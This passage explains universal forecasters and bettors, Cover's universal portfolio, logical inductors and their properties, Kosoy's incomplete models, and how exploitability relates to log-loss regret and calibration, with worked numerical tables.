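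The class no longer has a universal member if we require a program to compute the probabilities to any desired accuracy. Hutter shows that no forecaster of this kind dominates even the forecasters with exactly computable probabilities. The class also loses its universal member if we forbid bettors to discard money. *Monotonous betting strategies in warped casinos* (2018) reports a 2004 result by Downey and colleagues that no program can list the martingales whose wealth is approximable from below, and that none of these martingales keeps up with all the others to within a constant factor. Even so, Svozil constructs one that gets rich on every sequence on which any of them does. It is universal in the sense used for TradingFirm, but it isn't guaranteed to hold a fixed fraction of each member's wealth.

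### Bettors with a time limit

A fixed time limit gives a more practical result. *Resource bounded Kučera–Gács Theorems* (Nandakumar, S and Tiwari, 2026) presents a construction by Ambos-Spies, Neis and Terwijn for a class of bettors that can each calculate their wealth after n tosses in at most t(n) steps, for some suitable function t. One bettor that uses about t(n) × n × log n steps gets rich on every sequence on which any of them does. If the limit for the class is n² steps, the universal bettor uses about n³ log n, which after 1,000 tosses is roughly 10 billion steps compared with 1 million.

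The construction saves computation by starting the bettors very late. Bettor k joins after 2<sup>k</sup> tosses, with its wealth reset to $1 and a weight of 2<sup>−k</sup>. After a million tosses, the mixture runs only 19 bettors, whereas TradingFirm on day one million would run a million traders. The mixture also checks that each bettor kept to its time limit and bet fairly at every earlier toss, and freezes a bettor's capital from its first violation. These checks account for the factor n, and the number of bettors accounts for log n. The mixture doesn't have to check plausible worlds, because each toss settles the bets on it.

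Nandakumar and colleagues note that no polynomial-time bettor covers all polynomial-time bettors. Given any such bettor, we can use the diagonal argument to choose each result so that the bettor doesn't gain. Finding the first n results takes about 2n runs of the bettor's program, which is still polynomial time, so a polynomial-time rival can calculate the sequence and double its money on every toss. One bettor can cover them all if its time limit eventually exceeds every polynomial, as n<sup>log n</sup> does.

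Jack Lutz used time-limited bettors to measure the size of sets of sequences. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) defines a set as having measure zero for a given time limit if one bettor within that limit gets rich on every sequence in the set. The set of sequences beaten by bettors with n² steps has measure zero for polynomial time, because one bettor beats them all in n³ log n steps, which is less than n<sup>4</sup> for large n. The set of sequences beaten by at least one polynomial-time bettor does not have measure zero for polynomial time, because no single polynomial-time bettor beats them all.

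### Averaging over every fixed proportion

Thomas Cover's universal portfolio applies the same idea to investment. The class consists of investors who keep a constant proportion of their wealth in each asset, trading every day to restore those proportions. With two assets, there is one investor for every proportion between 0 and 1 that could be held in the first asset. Cover's investor divides its starting money evenly among all of them and never moves money from one to another.

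Suppose an investor spreads money evenly over all constant proportions b, where b is the fraction kept in the first of two assets. After n days, this investor has at least 1/(n + 1) of the wealth of the best constant proportion, whatever the prices did. The final wealth from any b is a sum over all the ways of choosing one asset each day. A way that picks the first asset k times contributes b<sup>k</sup>(1 − b)<sup>n−k</sup> times a number that depends only on prices. The average of b<sup>k</sup>(1 − b)<sup>n−k</sup> over all b is 1/(n + 1) divided by the number of ways to pick k days out of n. For any single b, it is at most 1 divided by that number, because the chance of exactly k heads in n tosses can't exceed 1. So each term of the average is at least 1/(n + 1) of the corresponding term for the best b.

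Suppose one asset is cash and the other is a stock that doubles one day and halves the next. Either alone gets nowhere, but an investor who restores an even split every day multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and then by 0.75, a gain of 12.5% every two days. No other constant proportion does better:

| Days | Cash or stock alone | Even split, restored daily | Universal portfolio | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
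| 2 | $1 | $1.13 | $1.08 | $0.38 |
| 20 | $1 | $3.25 | $2.34 | $0.15 |
| 200 | $1 | about $130,000 | about $34,500 | about $650 |

The universal portfolio does much better than its guarantee here, because proportions close to one half do nearly as well as one half itself.

The universal trader doesn't belong to the class. It starts with half its money in the stock, but after the first doubling the investors with more stock have more money, so its overall share in the stock rises to five ninths. This makes it harder to describe than the members of the class, but not hard to compute for two assets.

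Garivaltis (2017), in *Essays on Universal Portfolios*, treats the benchmark as an imaginary contract that pays what the best proportion, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. An investor who puts enough money into a universal portfolio can cover this contract whatever happens. For a 20-day contract on $1 and two assets, $21 is enough.

Unlike TradingFirm's fraction of a member's profit, the fraction 1/(n + 1) shrinks over time. This matters little when the best proportion's wealth grows exponentially. Vovk describes Cover's game by measuring each day's loss as minus the logarithm of the factor by which wealth grows. The universal portfolio's total loss then exceeds the best proportion's by at most ln(n + 1), or about 0.09% a day over 10,000 days. But if the best proportion has only turned $1 into $100 after 1,000 days, the universal portfolio is guaranteed only about 10 cents. And if both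 assets fall by 1% every day, so does the universal portfolio.

### Matching a class and winning everywhere

"A universal trader exists" and "no universal strategy exists" sound contradictory, but they use "universal" differently. With C for the class of traders, the first means

∃U ∀T ∈ C ∀P: if T exploits P, then U exploits P.

In words, there is one trader U such that, for every trader T in C and every market P, U exploits P if T does. TradingFirm satisfies this for the class of efficiently computable traders. The strategy that Svozil rules out would have to satisfy

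∃U ∀P: U makes a profit in P.

This requirement is unconditional, so U would have to profit even in markets where every member of C fails. Svozil's first result is that for every total computable U, there is a computable P in which U makes no profit. Conversely, for every computable P that moves each day, there is some T that profits in it. Neither result rules out a trader that matches a class it doesn't belong to. In LIA's market, for instance, TradingFirm never gets $1 ahead, but no efficiently computable trader exploits that market either, so the firm has nothing to match.

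The order also matters for the constants. Hutter writes dominance as

∃ρ ∀ν ∃w > 0 ∀x: ρ(x) ≥ w ν(x).

The fraction w may depend on the member ν, but it can't depend on the outcome x. Requiring one fraction for all members would usually be too strict. For ten coin tosses, there are 1,024 forecasters who are each certain of a different result. Since ρ's probabilities add up to at most 1, ρ must give some result a probability of 1/1,024 or less, so a fraction that works for all these forecasters can't be larger than that. This limit approaches zero as the number of tosses grows.

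Svozil's path is built against one trader, so others can still profit from it. For any computable path that moves every day, some computable trader can profit, but a random path can prevent any of them from profiting on average. Svozil shows that if a fair coin decides whether the price rises or falls by 10% each day, independently of the trader, the trader's expected gain over any fixed number of days is zero. This is also true of traders that use secret random numbers of their own, although some will profit by luck on any given run.

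## What inexploitable prices must learn

Garrabrant and colleagues derive dozens of properties of good reasoning from the logical induction criterion, although it doesn't mention patterns, frequencies or simplicity. Their basic method is always the same. They suppose that a market lacks some property and write down an efficiently computable trader that uses the lack to exploit the market. No such trader exploits a logical inductor, so every logical inductor has the property. The argument doesn't depend on how the market sets its prices, so it isn't specific to LIA.

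### Prices settle down

The proof that the price of every sentence converges is a simple example of the method. Suppose the price of φ never settles. Then there are two levels, say 40 and 60 cents, such that the price falls below 40 infinitely often and rises above 60 infinitely often.

In a simplified version of the proof, a trader buys one share when the price is below 40 cents and sells it when the price is above 60. Like the careful trader in the discussion of Budgeter, it gains at least 20 cents each time it buys and then sells, and it is never down by more than 40 cents, so it exploits the market.

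This trader switches abruptly at 40 and 60 cents, which the rules forbid. The full proof uses a trader that phases its orders in. If it already holds H shares, it buys (1 − H) × u shares, where u rises steadily from 0 at 45 cents to 1 at 40 cents and stays at 1 below that. It sells H × v shares, where v rises from 0 at 55 cents to 1 at 60 cents and stays at 1 above that. Its holding therefore always stays between zero and one share. One swing might look like this:

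| Price | Order | Shares held | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 cents | buy 0.20 | 0.20 | −8.8 cents |
| 42 cents | buy 0.48 | 0.68 | −29.0 cents |
| 39 cents | buy 0.32 | 1.00 | −41.4 cents |
| 57 cents | sell 0.40 | 0.60 | −18.6 cents |
| 61 cents | sell 0.60 | 0 | +18.0 cents |

To see that the trader always profits in the long run, imagine that it made all the same trades at 50 cents a share. Its cash would then be minus 50 cents times its holding, which is never below −50 cents. In fact it pays at most 45 cents for each share and receives at least 55, so it does at least 5 cents better on every share it buys or sells. On any day, then,

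cash ≥ −$0.50 + $0.05 × (total shares bought and sold so far).

The trader ends the day with exactly one share whenever the price is below 40 cents, and with none whenever it is above 60. Both happen infinitely often, so the number of shares traded and the trader's cash grow without limit. Its shares can't have negative value, so its net worth tends to infinity in every world, which is more than the definition of exploitation requires.

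The trader must also be efficiently computable. Its order depends on its holding, and therefore on every earlier price, but it can write out the whole calculation in about three lines for each day so far. The same proof works for any other pair of levels.

### Coherence in the limit

When prices converge, a trader can profit from any fault in their limits. Suppose φ is a theorem but its price tends to 95 cents. From some day s onwards, φ is on the deductive process's list and a share of it costs less than 96 cents. A trader that waits until day s and then buys one share a day gains at least 4 cents a day without risk.

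There may be no way to calculate s, but for every number there is a program that waits that many days before it starts to buy. One of these programs exploits the market, and the proof works without identifying which one.

If φ is refuted but its price stays above zero, a similar trader sells it. If φ and ψ cannot both be true, but the price of "φ or ψ" does not tend to the sum of their prices, a trader can repeat the corresponding Dutch book every day. A theorem that Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 implies that, without these faults, the limiting prices form a probability distribution over the worlds that the deductive process never excludes.

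However, it is easy to be right about theorems in the limit. A forecaster could charge nothing for a sentence until it appears on the list and $1 from then on. The price of every theorem would eventually reach $1, but the forecaster would never predict a theorem before the deductive process listed it.

### Believing theorems before their proofs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub> and so on in polynomial time, then every logical inductor's price for φ<sub>n</sub> on day n tends to $1, however long the proofs are. They call this provability induction.

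For example, suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this for all inputs at once. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "given the number n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2". Anyone can write φ<sub>n</sub> down immediately, and running the program proves it, but the deductive process may not list it until long after day n. A logical inductor must still price φ<sub>n</sub> close to $1 on day n, once n is large enough.

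Suppose instead that φ<sub>n</sub> costs less than 90 cents on day n for infinitely many n. A trader can buy a share of one such sentence, wait until the deductive process lists it, and then buy the next. It gains at least 10 cents each time and never has more than 90 cents at risk.

The trader has to check whether a share has settled, but working through the deductive process's list may take too long. It therefore spends only a limited number of steps on the check on day n, and treats the share as unsettled until a check finishes. This can delay its next purchase by centuries, but the proof still holds because every share settles eventually and the definition of exploitation has no deadline.

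Checking the nth sentence on the nth day is an arbitrary choice. The sentences φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>4</sub>, φ<sub>6</sub>, … also form an efficiently generated sequence, so the theorem applies to them too, and the market learns to believe φ<sub>2n</sub> by day n. The same is true of φ<sub>n²</sub> and φ<sub>10n³ + 3</sub>.

Another theorem shows that a logical inductor learns early to follow any pattern it will eventually follow. Suppose the price of each φ<sub>n</sub> reaches at least 70 cents at some point on or after day n. Then, for large n, the price must already be close to 70 cents or higher on day n. If it were below 60 cents on day n for infinitely many n, a trader could keep buying shares at that price and selling them later for nearly 70.

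Prices also come to reflect relations between sentences whose truth is still unknown. With the slow program, exactly one of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" is true for each n. The prices of these three sentences on day n must add up to nearly $1 for large n, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling one share of each and waiting. If the axioms imply that exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices must add up to nearly $3, even if nobody can tell which three are true.

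### Digits that look random

In some sequences, no efficient method can tell the true sentences from the false ones. Garrabrant and colleagues' example is the sentence "the A(n)th digit of π is a 7", where A(n) comes from the Ackermann function and grows so fast that no computer could reach the digit for any n above 4. A sensible price for this sentence on day n seems to be 10 cents.

Stating this as a theorem requires a definition of "looks random". The definition uses rules that give each sentence in the sequence a weight between 0 and 1, with infinite total weight. Each rule must be efficiently computable and may depend on the market's prices, but only continuously. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, under every such rule, the weighted proportion of true sentences tends to p. In particular, no such rule can pick out a subsequence where the sentences are true more often than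 usual. The theorem is that if a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of its nth sentence on day n tends to p.

Suppose the digits are pseudorandom with frequency 10%, but the price is below 6 cents infinitely often. A trader starts buying when the price falls below 8 cents, buys fully at 6 cents or less, and never holds more than one unsettled share in total. The quantities it buys are themselves weights of the kind in the definition, so in the long run 10% of its shares pay. Once that proportion stays above 9%, the trader's net worth in every plausible world is at least

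−$1 + $0.01 × (total shares bought so far),

where the $1 allows for unsettled shares and the cent is the difference between 9% and the most it pays. It can lose only a finite amount before then, so it exploits the market. If the price is too high infinitely often, a similar trader sells.

Provability induction is the special case in which p is 100%. A stronger version of the theorem lets p vary from day to day and tests only rules that put limited weight on sentences before the answers to earlier ones are known.

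The price of 10 cents assumes that these digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, which nobody has proved. If some efficient rule could pick out digits that are 7 more than a tenth of the time, a trader using it would profit from a constant price of 10 cents. Each of these sentences is eventually settled, so its price goes to $0 or $1.

### Theories, simplicity and the universal semimeasure

The earlier argument about a trader who keeps buying as the price falls shows that a sentence nobody ever proves or refutes has a limiting price above zero. That result covers one sentence at a time, but many theories, including ZFC, the standard theory of sets, have infinitely many axioms. A forecaster that gave each axiom an independent probability of 50% would give the first 20 together a probability of about one in a million, and all of them together a probability of zero.

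A logical inductor can't do this. Suppose a program can list the axioms of a theory, and they are consistent with everything the deductive process lists. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of "the first n axioms are all true" is at least some positive amount that doesn't depend on n. Otherwise, for every k, the price of one of these sentences would eventually fall below 2<sup>−k</sup> dollars. A trader could buy one share for each k and spend at most $1 in total. All the shares pay in a world where every axiom is true, and such a world always stays plausible, so the trader's possible profit would have no limit.

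If the axioms don't refute a sentence φ, its limiting price is at least C × 2<sup>−κ(φ)</sup>, where κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and the constant C is the same for all sentences. Simpler sentences therefore have higher minimum prices, which is a version of Occam's razor.

The strongest result of this kind concerns Solomonoff's universal forecaster M, also called the universal semimeasure. M is a semimeasure rather than a measure because its probabilities for "x followed by 0" and "x followed by 1" may add up to less than its probability for x.

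To compare M with a logical inductor, add symbols b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, b<sub>3</sub> and so on to the language, and let the axioms say nothing about them. Each stands for an unknown bit. Let P<sub>∞</sub>(x) be the limiting price of the sentence that the first bits are the string x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for some constant C above zero,

P<sub>∞</sub>(x) ≥ C × M(x) for every string x.

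Here too a trader can enforce the bound. If no such C existed, then for every k the market would eventually price some string x below 4<sup>−k</sup> × M(x). The trader sets aside 2<sup>−k</sup> dollars for each k and spends it only at such a price, which it can recognize because a program can calculate rising lower bounds on M. Each dollar buys shares whose average value under M is at least 4<sup>k</sup> dollars, so 2<sup>−k</sup> dollars buys shares with an average value of at least 2<sup>k</sup> dollars. The shares must be worth at least their average in some world, and that world stays plausible because the axioms don't constrain the bits. The trader spends at most $1 in total, and its possible gains have no limit.

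M does not dominate the limiting prices in return. Suppose the unknown bits encode an answer to every question of arithmetic. A logical inductor gives positive probability to the set of all answers consistent with Peano arithmetic. M gives this set probability zero, because otherwise a randomised program would have some chance of producing a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which is impossible. This is also why conditioning M on more axioms each day is not a good way to reason about arithmetic, since the probability of the axioms tends to zero and the conditional probabilities may then behave badly.

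### Universal inductors

A universal inductor is a logical inductor that starts without any theory. Its only basic sentences are of the form "the nth bit is 1", and its deductive process never lists anything. Its prices on each day form a probability distribution over infinite strings of bits, whereas LIA's prices need to be coherent only in the limit.

Constructing one takes a small change to MarketMaker. Suppose the furthest bit that the firm's order mentions on day n is the 20th. The market maker prices all 2<sup>20</sup> strings of that length so that the prices add up to $1, and treats later bits as fair coin tosses. A share of "the first bit is 1" is then a bundle with one share of each string that starts with 1. As before, the market maker looks for prices that stay fixed when it adjusts them in the direction of the order, but now it follows each adjustment by moving to the nearest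 list of prices that adds up to $1. At a fixed point, the firm can't profit, because its order amounts to selling strings that cost nothing, perhaps along with trading bundles of every string, which cost $1 and pay $1.

We can turn a universal inductor into an inductor for Peano arithmetic by giving every sentence of arithmetic its own bit and, each day, conditioning on the bits of the listed theorems being 1. The price of any other sentence is the conditional probability that its bit is 1. The same universal inductor works for set theory if the bits stand for sentences about sets and the list contains theorems of ZFC.

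This works because, as Garrabrant and colleagues prove, a logical inductor remains one when we condition it on further sentences and add them to the theory. A trader can always make a conditional bet by trading at the original prices. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 30, so the conditional price of φ given ψ is 60 cents. The trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.6 of a share of ψ:

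| World | Share of "φ and ψ" | 0.6 of a share of ψ, sold | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | +70 cents | −30 cents | +40 cents |
| only ψ true | −30 cents | −30 cents | −60 cents |
| ψ false | −30 cents | +30 cents | 0 |

This is a bet on φ at 60 cents that is called off if ψ is false. So if some trader could exploit the conditional prices, another could exploit the original prices by combining trades like these.

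Conditional prices can exceed 100% at first. If LIA has not yet learned how "and" works, it might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, which would make the conditional price of φ given ψ 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional prices at 100%. A universal inductor doesn't have this problem, because its prices are coherent every day.

### Models that describe only part of the data

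M competes with forecasters that give a probability to every possible string, but people often know much less about a source of data. They may know, for example, that every second bit repeats the bit before it, but not know what determines the other bits. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) adapts the method of logical induction to learn such regularities.

An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. In the example, the model contains every distribution under which each pair of bits is sure to match. Another of Kosoy's models describes a noisy sensor with readings 0, 1 and 2, and requires only that each reading always have a probability of at least 10%. This covers any process observed through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

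Kosoy proves that, for any countable list of incomplete models, some forecaster learns every true model on the list. If the actual distribution belongs to a model on the list, then with probability 1 the forecasts get arbitrarily close to that model. The distance to a model is the distance to the nearest distribution it allows, given the observations so far, and in the examples it gives more weight to the near future. For the pairs of bits, the forecaster's probability that the next pair matches tends to 1, and so does its probability that the pair a hundred pairs ahead matches.

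The forecasts converge to the model, but not necessarily to the actual distribution. The forecaster may never learn to predict the first bit of each pair, and an adversary may even choose that bit after seeing the forecasts. If several models on the list are true, the forecasts converge to each of them.

The forecaster's opponents are gamblers that each believe one of the models. If the forecaster gives the sensor's next reading only a 5% chance of being 0, a gambler can pay 5 cents for a share of "0" that is worth at least 10 cents on average under every distribution in the model. Kosoy shows that a bet like this exists whenever the forecast lies outside the model, and that a forecaster can set prices against a combination of all the gamblers, much as MarketMaker does against TradingFirm. No gambler can then make unlimited profit with a finite budget, so the forecasts must approach any true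 model.

This only works if the models are convex, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in a model is also in the model. Suppose a model contained only two distributions, one where a coin always lands heads and one where it always lands tails. A forecast of 50% would lie outside the model, but no gambler could be sure of a profit, because any bet at that price that gains under one distribution loses under the other.

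Kosoy's theorem makes weaker assumptions than the usual Bayesian approach, but its guarantee is also weaker. A Bayesian forecaster needs the actual distribution to be among its hypotheses, so it has to be more complex than the environment it predicts. In return, its forecasts become accurate for the whole future at once, while Kosoy's forecaster is guaranteed to do well only over a limited horizon. The theorem also ignores computation, showing that the forecaster exists without providing a program for it.

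### No computable deadline

The main objection to these results is that they are asymptotic. They imply that a logical inductor can't keep making certain mistakes forever, but they don't guarantee anything about its price for any sentence on any particular day. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed arbitrarily on finitely many days, so any such guarantee has to come from studying a particular algorithm, not from the criterion alone.

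Even then, no program can set a deadline for every sentence by which its price must come close to $1, and stay there, if the sentence is a theorem. Such a program would let us decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time.

Any computable method that tells theorems from other sentences in the limit, not just logical induction, must sometimes take longer than any given computable deadline allows. The proof uses only the facts that a program can compute the prices, that the prices of theorems tend to $1, and that the prices of other sentences don't. It therefore also applies to the forecaster that prices each sentence at $0 until it appears on the list.

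The proof also relies on the program setting a deadline for every sentence, including those that are not theorems. A program that sets deadlines only for theorems can exist, as a variation on LIA shows. In this variation, which is not in Garrabrant and colleagues' paper, the market maker sets the price of every listed sentence at exactly $1 and searches for the other prices as before. Buying or selling a listed sentence at $1 makes no profit or loss in any plausible world, so TradingFirm still can't exploit the market, and the prices still form a logical inductor. Every theorem costs $1 from the day the deductive process lists it, so a program can find a deadline for a theorem by running the deductive process until the theorem appears. If the sentence is not a theorem, the program runs forever.

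That kind of bound is not much use, because a logical inductor is meant to give high probabilities to theorems before anyone has proved them. Knowing how soon it will learn a pattern, such as the one in the slow program's outputs, would be more useful. No program can calculate this for every efficiently generated sequence, because those sequences include the same sentence repeated every day. Useful bounds may still exist for particular kinds of pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and the number of days its prices take to converge, but they don't quantify it. For LIA, the limits on each trader's profit restrict how often the market can make a given kind of mistake, but they don't determine when the last such mistake will happen.

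## Exploitation, regret and calibration

Learning theorists usually judge a forecaster by its regret, which is how much worse it did than the best member of some comparison class, or by its calibration, which is how well its probabilities match the frequencies of events. Both measures correspond to what particular traders could win by betting against the forecaster. The correspondence is simplest when bets settle every day, as bets on rain do.

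### Capital as a difference in log loss

Suppose a share of "rain" costs p dollars and pays $1 if it rains, while a share of "no rain" costs 1 − p dollars and pays $1 if it doesn't. A bettor who believes that the probability of rain is q spends a fraction q of its capital on "rain" and the rest on "no rain". Each dollar of capital then buys q/p shares of "rain" and (1 − q)/(1 − p) shares of "no rain", so rain multiplies the bettor's capital by q/p and a dry day multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, $1 becomes $1.60 if it rains and 40 cents if it doesn't.

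One share of each kind always pays $1 in total, so this bettor could get the same result by staking 60% of its capital on rain and keeping the rest in cash. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, identify this as the Kelly bet, which maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's capital if its belief is correct.

A forecaster's log loss for one day is ln(1/x), where x is the probability it gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 80% costs 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it doesn't. Over many days the factors q/p and (1 − q)/(1 − p) multiply, so their logarithms add up. If the bettor starts with $1, then

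ln(capital) = (total log loss of the prices) − (total log loss of the bettor's beliefs).

The right-hand side is the regret of the forecaster who set the prices, measured against the bettor's beliefs. The bettor's capital therefore stays below C dollars exactly when the regret stays below ln C. For example, a bettor who has turned $1 into $1,000 has beaten the forecaster by 6.9 units of log loss.

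The identity also covers bettors who don't think in probabilities. Suppose a bettor with capital K buys s shares of "rain". Its capital changes as if it had staked everything according to the belief

q = p + s × p(1 − p)/K.

In the earlier example, Skeptic had $1 and bought two shares at 30 cents, leaving it with $2.40 after rain and 40 cents otherwise. This amounts to a 72% belief in rain, since 72/30 is 2.4 and 28/70 is 0.4. The rule against going into debt is equivalent to requiring the belief q to lie between 0 and 1. So when bets settle daily, some bettor in a class exploits the prices exactly when the forecaster's regret against the corresponding beliefs has no upper limit. Those beliefs may depend on the price, as Skeptic's did.

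### Averaging forecasters

A forecaster can limit its regret against several others by averaging their probabilities. Forecaster i starts with a weight of w<sub>i</sub>, which is also its starting capital in dollars, and the weights add up to 1. Each day, the price is the average of their probabilities, weighted by current capital, and they bet at that price. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that purchases and sales then balance, so the forecasters win money only from one another and their total capital stays at $1.

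No forecaster can own more than the whole dollar, so forecaster i cannot multiply its capital by more than 1/w<sub>i</sub>. By the identity, the regret of the average against forecaster i never exceeds ln(1/w<sub>i</sub>). This limit holds for any number of days, even if an adversary chooses the weather.

Suppose forecaster A always says 80%, B always says 50% and C always says 20%. Their weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, and it rains on every day but the third:

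| Day | Price | Weather | A's capital | B's capital | C's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 25.0 cents | 50.0 cents | 25.0 cents |
| 1 | 50.0 cents | rain | 40.0 cents | 50.0 cents | 10.0 cents |
| 2 | 59.0 cents | rain | 54.2 cents | 42.4 cents | 3.4 cents |
| 3 | 65.3 cents | dry | 31.2 cents | 61.0 cents | 7.8 cents |
| 4 | 57.0 cents | rain | 43.8 cents | 53.5 cents | 2.7 cents |
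| 5 | 62.3 cents | rain | 56.2 cents | 42.9 cents | 0.9 cents |

The log losses over the five days are 2.50 for A, 3.47 for B, 6.66 for C and 3.31 for the prices. The prices' loss is already lower than B's and C's. The regret against A is 0.81, and A has multiplied its capital by e<sup>0.81</sup>, or 2.25. A can at most quadruple its capital, however long it forecasts well, so the regret against it can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39.

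C has lost almost all its capital, but if the next ten days are dry, it will recover to about 69 cents of the dollar.

### Dollar profits

TradingFirm is also a weighted mixture, but its members can be any continuous traders, so the prices that keep it from exploiting the market are not generally simple averages of beliefs.

LIA's limits on its traders' profits look less extreme on a logarithmic scale. For the twentieth trader on a budget of $10, the limit was about $3.2 billion, which would take more than 17 million years to reach at 50 cents a day. But a trader that reinvests its winnings, and whose bets settle at once, would need just over 28 doublings to reach it. In log loss, the limit on LIA's regret against such a trader is about 19.6.

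Traders who don't reinvest correspond to a different measure of error. Suppose a trader with belief q buys q − p shares each day. It gains (q − p)(y − p), where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A little algebra gives

(y − p)² − (y − q)² = 2(q − p)(y − p) − (q − p)².

The left-hand side is the forecaster's squared error minus the trader's. So the forecaster's regret in squared error is at most twice the trader's profit. For example, if p is 50%, q is 80% and it rains, the trader earns 15 cents, and the forecaster's squared error exceeds the trader's by 0.21.

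This guarantee ends if the trader exceeds its budget and Budgeter stops it. C could keep betting because it always staked a proportion of what it had left. The bound of ln(1/w<sub>i</sub>) therefore applies to every member of an average on every sequence of outcomes, whereas TradingFirm protects the forecaster only against traders whose losses stay limited.

### When regret only vanishes on average

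A forecaster's regret can grow more slowly than the number of days, which is the usual standard in learning theory, and the forecaster can still be exploitable. Laplace's rule, for example, is equivalent to an average that starts with a dollar spread evenly over all fixed probabilities between 0 and 1. Its regret against the best of these probabilities after T days is at most ln(T + 1), as with Cover's universal portfolio, or less than 0.007 a day over 1,000 days.

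If it rains on exactly half of the days, a bettor who always believes 50% turns $1 into about $25 after 1,000 days, $80 after 10,000 and $800 after a million. Its capital has no upper limit, so it exploits Laplace's rule. The bound for averages doesn't prevent this, because a dollar spread over a continuum of probabilities leaves nothing for 50% itself. If half the dollar were reserved for this bettor, its capital could never exceed $2, but only countably many bettors can have reserved shares.

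A bettor's regret is how far the logarithm of its wealth falls behind that of the best fixed bet in hindsight. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) treats regret of order ln n after n rounds as straightforward and obtains order ln ln n with probability 1. When n is a million, ln n is about 13.8 and ln ln n is about 2.6.

*Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) studies bettors who test a statistical hypothesis by betting against it. It proves that if a bettor's regret grows more slowly than time, so that its average regret vanishes, its wealth eventually grows at the best possible exponential rate. A forecaster who wants to keep every opponent's capital below some fixed sum needs more than vanishing average regret.

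### Calibration and the trader who enforces it

Foster and Vohra (2011) open *Calibration* by asking whether a forecast of a 25% chance of rain was wrong if it rains. Answering this takes forecasts and outcomes from many days. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 25% of the days given a 25% chance of rain, about 60% of the days given a 60% chance, and so on.

The usual measure of calibration error compares the number of rainy days with the number the forecasts imply. Let n(p) be the number of days with forecast p, and let m(p) be the number of those days with rain. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T<sup>2/3</sup>*, define the calibration error as the sum of |m(p) − p × n(p)| over all the forecasts used. Suppose it rains on 24 of 60 days with a forecast of 30%, and on 30 of 40 days with a forecast of 80%. Perfect calibration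 would require 18 and 32 rainy days, so the errors are 6 and 2, and the total is 8.

These errors are also profits that traders could have made. A trader who bought one share at 30 cents on each of the 60 days would have spent $18 and received $24. A trader who sold one share at 80 cents on each of the 40 days would have received $32 and paid out $30. The calibration error is what such traders, one for each price, would have earned if each had known whether to buy or sell.

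A trader who buys a whole share every time has no limit on its losses, so Vovk and colleagues make the order proportional to capital. Their trader starts with $1. Whenever the price falls in a chosen band, it buys ε shares for each dollar it currently has, where ε is at most ½. (It phases its orders out near the edges of the band, to keep them continuous.) Each day in the band multiplies its capital by 1 + ε(y − p). Suppose its capital never exceeds C dollars. Since ln(1 + t) is at least t − t² when t is between −½ and ½, after N days in the band

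ε × (sum of y − p over those days) − ε²N ≤ ln C.

Dividing by εN gives

average of y − p ≤ ε + ln C/(εN).

So a limit on the trader's capital limits how far the frequency of rain can exceed the average price in that band. If the trader sells instead, it limits how far the frequency can fall below the average price.

For ten bands we need 20 such traders, each starting with 5 cents. The forecaster can use defensive forecasting to keep the traders' total capital from rising above $1, so no trader can multiply its capital by more than 20. With ε at 0.02, the frequency of rain after 10,000 days in a band is within 3.5 percentage points of the average price there. The gap can't be guaranteed to fall below ε, but adding traders with smaller and smaller values of ε brings it to zero in the long run.

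With the best choice of ε for a given N, the total error in a band can reach 2√(N ln C), so it can grow without limit even though the trader's capital can't. Correct forecasts also make errors of this size, so this growth isn't a flaw in the method. If each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, the number of rainy days in 10,000 typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, and nobody can profit from the difference by betting at 50 cents.

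Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecast of 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, but a trader who buys before each wet day gains 50 cents each time. Vovk and colleagues note that a forecaster can ignore all its data and still be calibrated. They address this by letting the trader's order depend on the data as well as the price.

Calibration is also harder to judge for mathematical statements, because many of them may be true or false together. For example, a list of sentences might come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where the sentences in a cluster are all true if a particular remote digit of π is even and all false otherwise. A price of 50 cents seems right for each sentence. But by the end of the billion-sentence cluster, that cluster makes up 90% of the list, so either at least 90% or at most 10% of the sentences so far are true. A trader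 who doesn't know the digit can't profit from this, since buying a share in every sentence of the cluster amounts to a single huge bet on that digit.

Logical inductors therefore satisfy only a qualified form of calibration. For example, if the axioms settle every sentence in a sequence, the proportion of true sentences among those priced at about 80 cents can converge only to about 80%. If the proportion doesn't converge, it keeps returning to about 80% but may be far from it in between.

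### How fast calibration error must grow

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can keep its expected calibration error to order T<sup>2/3</sup> over T days, even if an adversary chooses the weather. The forecaster must randomise its forecasts, and the adversary must choose each day's weather without seeing that day's forecast. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) credits Oakes and Dawid with showing in 1985 that, without randomising, no forecaster can guarantee an average error that tends to zero.

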